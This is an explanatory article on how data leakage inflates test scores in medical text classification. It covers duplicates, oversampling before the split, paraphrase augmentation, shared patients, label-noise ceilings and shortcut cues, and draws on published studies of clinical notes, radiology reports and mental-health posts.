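# Near-Perfect Accuracy in Medical Text Classification as a Sign of Data Leakage

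## What does a test score measure, and what is data leakage?

Medical text classification uses software to label medical writing, such as doctors' notes, dictated reports or patients' posts in online forums. The software learns from labelled texts, and researchers then score it on other labelled texts that they held back. Some studies report that the software labelled 95 to 100 percent of the held-back texts correctly. Such a result can be genuine, but it can also come from data leakage, in which the software receives information from or about the held-back texts during training that it would not have in real use. The score then partly reflects the leaked information and may not hold for new patients.

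One typical task is to classify transcribed medical reports by specialty. The reports often come from MTSamples, a website where transcriptionists share samples of their work. MTSamples reports are free text under headings that vary by specialty, and they average 589 words, according to *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021). In *Clinical Domain Classification from Medical Transcriptions*, Pottipati and Polamreddy (2026) collected 5,013 of them in 40 specialties of very unequal size, with 1,105 reports for surgery and six for hospice and palliative care.

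Another task is to find adverse drug events, the harms that medicines cause. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, used 505 hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had marked every drug name and any harm linked to it. In one version of the task, the software must decide whether the note links each drug mention to a harm. The correct answer was yes for 606 of the 10,575 mentions (5.7 percent) in the notes held back for testing.

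Researchers also sort mental-health posts by condition. For *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) assembled 262,276 records from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical forums, labelled anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. The label generally comes from the forum where the post appeared, and no clinician diagnosed the writers.

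### Training, validation and test sets

The software (the "model") learns from one part of the data, called the training set. Researchers use a second part, the validation set, to choose the model's settings, such as the decision threshold (the confidence level required to flag a drug). They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to calculate the published score. Wu and colleagues kept 202 of their 505 summaries for testing. They split the other 303 into five parts, trained the model on four, tuned the decision threshold on the fifth, and repeated this until they had used each part once for tuning. This rotation is called cross-validation. Many studies with little data also use it to calculate the final score, with each part serving once as the test set.

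The *Cross-validation* page in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, explains that some data should be held back for testing because a model that only repeated the labels of its training samples would score perfectly on those samples and predict nothing useful about others. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as a real example. This method gives each record the label of the most similar training record. If the test record is also in the training set, the most similar record is its own copy, so the answer is always right.

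A test score estimates how often a model will be right about future cases. The estimate is fair only if the test records come from the same population as those cases and are independent of the training records. In practice, independence means that a test record should resemble the training records no more closely than a future case will.

Most studies use a random split, which assigns each record to training or test by chance. This is enough when the records are unrelated. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, warn that shuffling a text collection without regard to its context can put similar items on both sides. Suppose a clinic's files hold ten notes per patient and a researcher assigns each note to training with a probability of 80 percent. For any note in the test set, the chance that none of the patient's other nine notes is in training is 0.2 to the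 ninth power, or about one in two million. A grouped split, which keeps all of a patient's notes on one side, prevents this overlap.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a high accuracy score can mislead if one class is much more common than another. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 drug mentions in a hypothetical test involve a harm, a model that labels every mention harmless is 95% accurate but misses all 50 harms.

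| | Model's label: harm | Model's label: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: harm | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Truth: no harm | 5 | 945 | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 955 of 1,000, or 95.5 percent. Yet the model missed four harms out of five. Precision for the class "harm" is the share of the model's "harm" labels that are correct, 10 of 15, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real harms that the model found, 10 of 50, or 0.20. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low when either of them is low:

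$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.31 for "harm" and 0.98 for "no harm". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.64, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A program that labelled every mention "no harm" would be 95 percent accurate without finding any harms.

Wu and colleagues' results show the same gap on real notes. One of their best models, given the 15 words on either side of each drug name, had a micro-F1 of 0.965 and a macro-F1 of 0.82. Micro-F1 pools all decisions before the calculation, and it equals accuracy when every record gets exactly one label. Answering "no" to all 10,575 test mentions would have scored about 0.943. Most of the 0.965 is therefore due to the rarity of harms, and leakage isn't needed to explain it.

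### Leakage, and four ways for texts to overlap

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012), an early formal account, defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it more broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship is absent from the population the study makes claims about, so the test score is usually too high.

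Sasse and colleagues describe a study that reported 91 percent accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain images. The journal paper was retracted because the choice of input features had leaked information.

In medical text, the most important kind of leakage here is overlap between the training and test records. The invented examples below illustrate its four forms.

| Overlap | In the training set | In the test set |
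|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-duplicate record | "Seen 3 May for asthma review, chest clear." | "Seen 4 May for asthma review, chest clear." |
| Piece or synthetic copy made before the split | The first half of a man's discharge summary | The second half of the same summary |
| Paraphrase | "I can't sleep and I dread the mornings." | "Sleep won't come, and mornings fill me with dread." |
| Shared patient or author | A woman's clinic note from March | Her clinic note from June |

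When some classes are rare, researchers often oversample them by adding copies or artificial records until the classes are similar in size. A popular method, SMOTE, represents each text as a list of numbers and creates new records at points between two similar records of the same class. If researchers do this before separating the training and test data, an artificial training record may derive partly from a test record. Pottipati and Polamreddy found that none of the models they trained on the original reports had an F1 above 0.20. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, reached 0.996 after SMOTE. They describe balancing the dataset first and then training and measuring on the balanced version, which allows this overlap.

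Paraphrases can arise when patients repost their own stories, but many are made deliberately through augmentation. Augmentation creates extra training texts by altering existing ones, for instance by swapping synonyms or deleting words. In the collection of Boulila and colleagues, 113,081 of the 262,276 records are altered versions of other posts. The researchers call an original and all its altered versions a lineage group.

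Two notes about the same patient may have almost no sentences in common but still repeat the patient's history, medicines and the doctor's usual phrasing. Sasse and colleagues describe a similar problem with twins in brain-imaging data, where putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set is like duplicating a record with some noise added. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the study's claim. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when the claim is about a population with the same dependence between records. A hospital that wants to label more notes about its existing patients can reasonably test on such notes, but they are not a valid test for a study that claims its results apply to new patients.

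Overlap between records is different from an input that reveals the label, such as a list of blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure.

### How alike are two texts?

"Near-duplicate" means little until someone says how near. The usual measures compare wording, and two short invented sentences are enough to show how they work:

- The patient denies chest pain and shortness of breath today.
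- The patient reports chest pain and shortness of breath today.

A shingle is a run of consecutive words. If each run is five words long, each of these ten-word sentences has six shingles, starting with "the patient denies chest pain" in one and "the patient reports chest pain" in the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. The changed word appears in three of each sentence's six shingles, so the sentences share the other three. Together they have nine distinct shingles, so their similarity is 3/9, or 0.33.

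Cosine similarity starts from a vector, a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number may be a simple count or a weight that favours rare words. For vectors *u* and *v* it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The two sentences share nine words that occur once in each. With simple counts, each vector has length √10, so the result is 9/10, or 0.90, regardless of word order. A neural network can also produce the vectors, using learned features instead of word counts, and then two texts can score high with few words in common.

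Cut-offs for near-duplicates vary. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling*, a textbook chapter about web pages, gives four-word shingles as typical and a Jaccard threshold of 0.9 as an example. Boulila and colleagues use five-word shingles with a threshold of 0.8, and add a second check at a cosine of 0.90 on learned features. Text length also affects the similarity score. Changing one word lowered the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences to 0.33, but the same change in the middle of a 589-word report would lower it only to about 0.98.

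Neither number measures meaning, so a cosine cut-off of 0.90 on word counts would still pair the two sentences even though they describe opposite findings. Elangovan and colleagues found the same problem in a collection of film reviews. The training text "good movie" matched the test text "it's still not a good movie" with a similarity of 100 percent, because their count ignored very common words.

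### The general taxonomy and what came after it

The standard map of leakage is the one by Kapoor and Narayanan. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which between them identified 294 affected papers, and sorted the errors into eight types under three headings:

- Poor separation of training and test data: no test set at all, processing steps such as oversampling applied to the whole dataset, selection of input features on the whole dataset, and duplicates.
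- Illegitimate input features, which form a single type because judging them takes knowledge of the field.
- A test set that does not represent the population of interest: test data older than the training data, related records on both sides, and biased sampling.

This taxonomy has categories for duplicates, oversampling before the split and shared patients, but no separate category for paraphrases. Paraphrases fall somewhere between duplicates and related records, which may be one reason checks overlook them.

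By May 2024, the count had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain. The list has no separate entry for medical text. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

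Newer work also covers language models, which train on huge amounts of public text that may include the test set. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired contamination, and argues that keeping a test set private prevents only the direct kind. For clinical notes, *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) offers a checklist that covers patients who appear in both the training and test sets, near-duplicate notes, headers or metadata that encode the answer, and evaluation texts used in tuning or prompts.

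Other researchers have measured how much each type of leakage adds to a score. They used tables of numbers and categories, and scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons of a clean and a leaky procedure on eight datasets. Copying a fifth of the test records into training raised AUC by 1.5 percentage points on average. Choosing input features using the test labels added 1.9 points. Rescaling the data before the split, which textbooks commonly warn against, made almost no difference.

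In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) sorted leakage by mechanism and came to a similar view of rescaling after experiments on 2,047 datasets. Estimation leakage, such as rescaling on the full dataset, changed AUC by at most half a point in nearly every test. Selection leakage, such as choosing among models by their test scores, added about four points in its stronger forms. Memorization of copied records had the largest effects, above seven points at the extreme, and they grew with the model's capacity to fit individual records. Boundary leakage, which arises when a random split ignores an order or grouping that will apply in real use, added 2.3 points on average where the data changed over time.

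These gains are modest compared with a rise in F1 from 0.20 to 0.996, and Roth leaves open whether the figures apply to text. One reason to expect larger effects in text is that a report of several hundred words contains far more detail that a model can use to match it to its copy than the 18 input features of the median dataset in Roth's collection.

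## Why should a score near 100% raise suspicion, and when is it real?

A test score measures how often a model agrees with the labels in the test set. People or programs assigned those labels, and some are wrong, so a model that classifies every text correctly will still score below 100 percent. These errors limit how high a model can score without leakage, and for many clinical tasks the limit is probably below 99 percent.

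### How wrong labels limit the score

Take a test with two classes in which a share *e* of the labels is wrong. Suppose the errors fall at random, so that nothing in a text predicts whether its label is wrong. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of texts that it really classifies correctly. An answer counts as correct in two situations. Either the model and the label are both right, which happens for a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the texts, or both are wrong, which happens for a share (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two classes, two wrong answers always match. The measured accuracy is therefore

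$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the measured score rises with *a* and reaches its maximum of 1 − *e* when the model makes no mistakes. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a flawless model scores 95 percent, and a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 90.5 percent.

Suppose a study reports 99 percent accuracy on such a test. If the test has 1,000 texts and 50 wrong labels, the model's answers differed from only 10 labels, so they matched at least 40 of the wrong ones. The model could not have inferred those wrong labels from the texts, because the errors are random. Duplicates can explain the match. If a mislabeled test text has a copy in the training set with the same wrong label, a model that has memorized the copy will repeat the error, and the test will count it as correct.

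A small test may happen to contain few wrong labels, which lets a model score higher than the label error rate would usually allow. If each label has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a test of 100 texts has at most one wrong label about 4 percent of the time, and a flawless model would then score 99 or 100 percent. For that model to score at least 99 percent on 1,000 texts, ten or fewer labels would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is negligible.

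Models usually score below the ceiling, partly because they learn from wrong labels. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) derives a neural network's accuracy when the training and test labels have the same rate of random error. With two classes and 5 percent of labels wrong, the accuracy is 90.5 percent, because the network mislabels new texts as often as its training labels are wrong. The formula fits experimental results closely enough that it can be used to estimate a dataset's error rate from a network's test score.

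### How reliable are clinical labels?

The share of wrong labels is hard to measure directly, so researchers often report how much annotators agree. In *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms*, three people marked symptoms in physicians' notes and agreed 88.9 percent of the time. That figure includes the many passages in which the annotators found nothing to mark. In *CheXpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) asked two clinicians to judge 540 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and the two agreed on 78.2 percent.

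Other studies measure agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is complete. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, annotators who rated the sentiment of 300 intensive-care notes reached only 0.19. Agreement is much higher when the question is concrete. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2021), two neuroradiologists sorted 3,000 reports into normal and abnormal with a kappa of 0.87.

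Some researchers have rechecked finished test sets for errors. For *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, they reviewed 200 random cases from a set of Japanese clinical texts and found that 8 (4 percent) needed at least one correction, even though annotators had already settled their disagreements. The task was to mark clinical terms, so one case could contain many labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated auditor flagged 279 of the 1,047 test items (26.6 percent) in MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, as likely errors. A physician reviewed only seven suspicious items but agreed with the auditor on all of them.

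*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* proposes agreement between annotators as an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance, based on work with tweets. For accuracy, the true bound can be higher. If two annotators each independently mislabel 6 percent of the texts in a two-class task, they agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7 percent, but a flawless model would match either of them 94 percent of the time. Agreement of 89 percent is thus compatible with an accuracy of 94 percent, but 99 percent would need another explanation. A third annotator who settles disagreements raises the bound further.

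*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that errors in the reference labels also affect F1, lowering its measured value for most class frequencies.

### When label errors follow a rule

The ceiling argument fails if a model can predict the labeling errors from the text. This happens when a program made the labels, because the program makes the same mistake whenever the same wording appears.

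CheXpert is one such program. It searches chest X-ray reports for words linked to 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, and applies grammatical rules to decide whether the report affirms the finding, denies it, is uncertain about it or does not mention it. McDermott and colleagues trained a BERT model, CheXpert++, on 602,855 report sentences with CheXpert's labels. On 29,166 sentences that were not in the training set, the model matched CheXpert 99.81 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have matched about 91 percent of the time.

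The clinicians, however, agreed with CheXpert on only 69.8 and 71.6 percent of their 540 sentences. McDermott and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences for each type of label, so rare and difficult labels count for more in this sample than in ordinary reports. *CheXbert* (2020) also found many errors in CheXpert's labels, which had an F1 of 0.743 against radiologists' labels. If CheXpert had made errors at random at anywhere near these rates, CheXpert++ could not have matched 99.81 percent of its labels. CheXpert++ could score so high because it learned CheXpert's rules, including the faulty ones.

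CheXpert++ did not copy all of CheXpert's errors. In a sample of the rare cases where the two systems disagreed, a clinician preferred the CheXpert++ label 60 percent of the time and the CheXpert label 27 percent of the time. Some of CheXpert's mistakes were probably too irregular for the model to learn.

The 99.81 percent is a real result for McDermott and colleagues' purpose, which was to build a faster replacement for CheXpert. It would be far too high as an estimate of how well the model understands X-ray reports. The ceiling is therefore most useful when people wrote the labels and made errors with no obvious pattern.

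### How much overlap does a score of 99 percent take?

Copies can lift a score above the ceiling only if there are enough of them. Let *d* be the share of test records that overlap with the training set, and call the remaining test records clean. The reported accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$\text{reported accuracy} = d \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{overlapping}} + (1-d) \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}}$$

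Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 percent of the test records that are not in its training data, and all of those that are, because it has memorized them. If a fifth of the test records are also in the training data, the reported accuracy is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 85, or 88 percent. For the reported accuracy to reach 99 percent, the overlap must be (99 − 85) / (100 − 85), or about 93 percent of the test records.

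| Accuracy on clean records | Overlap needed to report 95% | Overlap needed to report 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 97% |
| 85% | 67% | 93% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | none | 80% |
| 98% | none | 50% |

The row for 95 percent also applies to a flawless model when 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random, because those errors cap its score at 95 percent. It can reach 99 percent only if its training data contains copies of four-fifths of the test records, with the same labels.

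Published results fit the formula. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted Reddit and Twitter posts into nine mental-health categories. Of their 12,178 test posts, 166 (1.4 percent) had a near-duplicate in the training set, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Their classifier was right on 96.4 percent of those posts and 91.8 percent of the others. Because there were so few near-duplicates, excluding them lowered overall accuracy only from 91.9 to 91.8 percent.

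The X-ray reports had far more overlap because radiologists reuse template sentences. McDermott and colleagues split the data by report, yet about 61 percent of the 75,748 test sentences also occurred in the training set. CheXpert++ matched 99.93 percent of the labels on the full test set and 99.81 percent on the unseen sentences, which implies that it matched almost exactly 100 percent on the repeated ones. The overlap raised the score by only 0.12 points because the model already matched nearly every label on unseen sentences.

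A few duplicates therefore cannot raise a mediocre model's score to near 100 percent. That takes nearly total overlap between the training and test sets, which can happen when researchers add copies of their records before a random split. If they make four altered versions of every text and then randomly put 80 percent of all the texts in training, 99.8 percent of test texts have at least one other version of themselves in training. Even one added copy of each record produces an overlap of 80 percent, enough to raise accuracy from 85 percent without leakage to 97 percent.

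These calculations assume that the model classifies every overlapping record correctly. It may do worse on loose paraphrases than on exact copies. If it gets only 98 percent of the overlapping records right and a smaller share of the clean ones, no amount of overlap will bring its overall accuracy to 99 percent.

### Inputs that already contain the answer

A model can also score near 100 percent without any overlap between records if its input contains the label in another form. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) describes an extreme case in two public datasets of autism questionnaires, for which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95 percent. Each record contains ten answers, a total score, some personal details and a label for autistic traits.

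Ben Ammar and Karamti compared the labels with the questionnaire scores and found that in all 1,054 toddler records, the label was positive if the score was above 3 and negative otherwise. In the data for older children and adults, every positive record had a score of at least 6, but so did 1,076 of the negative ones. The labels came from the questionnaire, not from a clinician's diagnosis, so a model that receives the answers only has to learn the scoring rule.

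The researchers then removed the revealing inputs in steps. With the total score included, the best models had an AUC of 1.000. Without the score but with the ten answers, the best AUC was 0.946. With only age, sex, family history of autism and jaundice at birth, it was 0.766. Even the 0.766 was partly due to how Ben Ammar and Karamti had merged the datasets, because age shows which dataset a record belongs to. In the merged data, 69 percent of the toddlers had a positive label, against about 30 percent of the others.

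Timing can have the same effect. Hospitals assign diagnostic codes to each stay, mainly for billing, and finalize them after the patient has left or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well these codes alone "predict" death in hospital, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Only 2 percent of the admissions ended in death, but three standard models reached AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976.

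Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions by date and removed patients from the test set who also appeared in training, so shared patients cannot explain the result. It could come from the codes themselves, because the strongest predictors in one model included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. A doctor making a forecast at admission would not have these codes yet.

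The practice is common despite explicit warnings in the database's documentation. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same hospital stay, 37 (40 percent) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs.

These two studies used tables and codes, but clinical notes can also reveal an outcome. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, give the example of a sepsis model whose input includes the start of antibiotic treatment. A note that mentions the antibiotics would provide the same hint. Whether an input leaks the answer depends on when someone will use the model. A discharge summary is unsuitable for predicting a complication during the stay it describes, because the doctor wrote it afterwards. It is suitable for software that assigns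 billing codes, since human coders also work from the finished notes.

### Labels that record where a text came from

Kallstenius and colleagues warn that high accuracy on mental-health posts labelled by forum shows that a model can distinguish the language of different communities, not that it can diagnose anyone. Each forum has its own topics and vocabulary, and some people who post there do not have the condition the forum is about.

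Human checks only partly validate the labels. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) reports agreement above 0.8 between annotators for all four of its datasets, but annotators can agree on what a post seems to be about without knowing anything about the writer's health.

Forum labels also let models use shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset but have little to do with the medical question. The simplest shortcut is the name of the condition. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) found "anxiety" or a related word in 69.3 percent of the posts from an anxiety forum. They removed the few posts that appeared in more than one part of the split, then tested several models on the original posts and again after deleting the names of all four conditions in the dataset.

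Every model that Huynh and Pham tested on both the original and altered posts did worse on the altered ones. The F1 for anxiety fell by 8.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model with no training on these posts, by about 13 points for two BERT-type models, and by 25.4 points, from 0.812 to 0.559, for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that they had trained on the posts. Some of the loss may reflect the damage to the sentences, and the word "anxiety" is a relevant clue to the condition. But a screening tool is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition, and the original scores give little information about how well the models would identify them.

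None of these models came close to 100 percent, even with the keywords in place. A source cue can be much stronger. Outside medicine, Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which studies routinely report 99 percent accuracy. All the real articles came from one news agency, and the fake ones came from other outlets. Real and fake articles never shared a subject label, so a model that received only that label, such as "worldnews", had an F1 of 1.000.

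The collection also had ordinary leakage. About 19 percent of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set, and 99.2 percent of the real articles contained the agency's name. When Verma removed the duplicates, the name and the subject field, the F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The model could still recognize the agency's writing style, and deleting the 1,000 most informative words left an F1 of 0.926. The models' AUCs on short political statements from another collection were between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

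A medical dataset has the same weakness if its positive and negative cases come from different places. Lasko and colleagues describe a case where researchers collect mostly positive patients from one source and mostly negative patients from another, then number them in order. The patient number alone can then be used to predict the diagnosis. In text, a clinic's letterhead or a doctor's standard phrases could also give away the diagnosis.

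### High scores that held up at other hospitals

Some near-perfect scores are genuine. Wood and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a head MRI report from King's College Hospital in London described anything abnormal. They kept all of a patient's reports on the same side of the split, and a third neuroradiologist settled any disagreement over the labels. The model's AUC was 0.991, and it differed by 0.001 on 500 reports from another London hospital trust.

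The task is easy because a radiologist has already interpreted the scan, and the report says what it shows, often in a stock phrase. In one normal report, the model gave the most weight to the words "normal", "intracranial" and "appearances". A much simpler method, which averages a report's word vectors, had an AUC of 0.969.

Wood and colleagues also compared the model's answers with labels that neuroradiologists assigned from the scans themselves. The AUC for normal versus abnormal fell to 0.973. For blood vessel abnormalities, it fell from 0.956 to 0.883, partly because radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. The near-perfect score is therefore a fair measure of how well the model classifies reports, but a less reliable guide to what the scans show.

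Even on this easy task, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on abnormal and on normal reports) was only 95.9 percent, and it misclassified about one report in 25. A hurried reader could mistake its AUC of 0.991 for 99 percent accuracy.

*Early-stage COVID-19 pandemic observations on pulmonary embolism using nationwide multi-institutional data harvesting* also reports a strong result, for software that identifies pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) from radiology reports. Reviewers at 12 institutions checked 1,200 reports the software had marked positive and 1,200 it had marked negative, and the software was right on 98 percent of them. This task is probably easy for the same reason, since the report on a scan for a suspected clot says whether there is one. Because the reviewers checked equal numbers of positive and negative reports, the more common class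 did not inflate the accuracy.

That kind of inflation can make a good result look perfect. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* tested how well a language model found errors in 44,839 reports from a second hospital. The model's accuracy rounded to 1.00, but its balanced accuracy was 0.94 and its macro-F1 was 0.93. It worked well at the new hospital, though not as well as the accuracy suggests.

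### Telling leakage, shortcuts and easy tasks apart

Overlap, shortcuts and easy tasks can all produce the same headline score, but they respond differently when researchers change the data.

| Change | If records overlap | If the model uses a shortcut | If the task is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep related records on one side of the split | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Train on a small fraction of the data | Score falls steeply | Score stays high | Score stays high |
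| Give the model only the suspected cue | Low score | Score close to the original | Low score, unless the cue is the finding itself |
| Test on new texts from elsewhere with expert labels | Score falls to the level of the clean records | Score falls, sometimes to chance | Score holds |

The first change tests most directly for overlap. If a model still scores 99 percent after a proper grouped split, the score did not come from related records, but it may have come from another kind of leakage, as the diagnostic codes show.

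Training on less data works as a test because it removes most of the copies. Verma reached an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 news articles, 2 percent of the training data, which suggests a simple and widespread cue. But Wood and colleagues needed only about 1,600 training reports for their MRI model, so fast learning does not distinguish a shortcut from an easy task. The test also works poorly if each record has dozens of altered versions, because a small sample may still contain a version of most test records.

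New data can show whether a model relies on a shortcut or the task is easy, but only if the shortcut doesn't work on that data. When Verma trained on older news articles and tested on later ones, the scores barely changed, because the agency's style had not changed either. A split by topic revealed more. One neural network had an F1 of 0.9995 on the validation set but 0.26 on articles about new topics. The validation set didn't reveal this drop because its articles covered the same topics as the training set.

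A lower score at another hospital does not prove leakage. Lasko and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in their patients, how they define a disease and how they record it. They cite CheXNet, a chest X-ray model whose developers first split the data by image, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. After the developers corrected this, the model still did worse at other hospitals. A model can also score higher on outside data if those data contain more easy cases.

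Clinicians can also relabel a sample of the test set and check the model's answers where the original label was wrong. If the task is merely easy, those answers should usually match the clinicians' labels. If the model repeats the original errors, either a rule produced them and the model has learned it, or the training set contains copies of those texts with the same mistakes.

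## How do duplicate and near-duplicate records raise the score?

How much duplicates inflate a test score depends mostly on how many test texts have a copy in the training data. Medical collections contain copies for several ordinary reasons.

### Where copies come from

Doctors write only part of a hospital note themselves. They paste the rest from the patient's earlier notes or insert it from templates, which are standard passages prepared in advance. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which 18 percent of the text was the note writer's own, 46 percent came from earlier notes and 36 percent came from templates. The proportions vary with seniority. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, which covers 60,127 notes, doctors in training pasted half of their text and typed 16 percent, while senior doctors pasted 17 percent and took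 57 percent from templates.

Pasted text mostly repeats within one patient's file, whereas templates put the same sentences into many patients' notes. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2023) found both kinds of repetition in about four million intensive-care notes. Some repeated sentences serve legal or billing purposes, for example "I saw and examined the patient" or a statement that needle and sponge counts were correct after an operation. Others describe normal findings, like the stock sentences in McDermott and colleagues' X-ray reports.

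Automatic reports can also be near-duplicates. In 2018, Gabriel, Kuo and colleagues, in *Identifying and characterizing highly similar notes in big clinical note datasets*, grouped similar notes from hospitals in San Diego. The 17 largest groups, each with more than 1,000 notes, consisted entirely of short automatic reports, such as electrocardiogram readings, that used identical vocabulary for many different patients.

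People online repost their own messages and those of others. Boulila and colleagues checked 22,380 original mental-health posts in a test set against the training posts and found that 83 (0.37 percent) had a near-duplicate in the training set, because of reposting or a shared template. Repetition can be more common during emergencies. Mu, Jin and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when users posted about vaccination in nearly the same words within a short time (*Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, 2024).

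Researchers can also create duplicates by merging public collections that draw on the same source. The n2c2 repository holds hospital notes from a series of research competitions, some of which reused the same notes. Landi and colleagues removed the reused notes before they merged the files. A single collection may also contain copies. MTSamples lists some reports under more than one specialty, so the copies have conflicting labels.

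Text generated by language models is a newer source of duplicates. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, analysed 2.51 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that language models produced from 167,034 patient narratives. They classified 79.4 percent of the output as redundant. Most of this arose because the software attached the narrative, or sentences from it, to each extracted fact, so a narrative recurred 42.8 times on average. Another 11.9 percent of the output was generated text repeated word for word across records. Putting all of a patient's records in the same set would not stop that text from appearing in both the training and test sets.

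### Repetition within a patient's file

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) is the largest study of repetition in hospital notes. It covers all 104 million notes that staff of a Pennsylvania health system wrote about adult patients between 2015 and 2020. A word counted as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's file. By this measure, 50.1 percent of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from colleagues' notes.

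An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Text Duplications* (Digan, Wack and colleagues, 2019), found a lower figure. In about 650,000 documents from a Paris hospital, 33 percent of the text repeated other documents about the same patient. The researchers had first deleted letterheads and other administrative text, which made up 36 percent of all characters, so this figure is not directly comparable with the later one. Both studies probably underestimate repetition because they looked for identical passages and would miss summaries and paraphrases.

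These percentages do not measure overlap between training and test sets. A note with half its words repeated from earlier notes is not a copy of any one of them. Repetition within a patient's file causes no overlap if researchers use a split grouped by patient.

Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, measured how much of the repetition occurs between different patients' notes. They compared notes of the same type and calculated the share of words that lined up in sequence. The average was 29 percent for two notes about the same patient and 2.9 percent for notes about different patients, even though all the patients shared a chronic disease. Cohen and colleagues excluded note types based on templates, where the overlap between patients would be greater.

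Gabriel and colleagues compared whole notes, so their figures are more useful for estimating leakage. They used four-word shingles and counted two notes as similar if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.7. Of 1,528,940 notes from San Diego, 304,418 (20 percent) were similar to at least one other note. In MIMIC-III, an older version of the public Boston database, the figure was 310,230 of 2,065,096 (15 percent). The researchers then checked 100 groups of two notes from San Diego by hand. The two notes were about the same patient in 86 groups and about different patients in the other 14. Splitting the data by patient would therefore keep most, but not all, of these pairs together.

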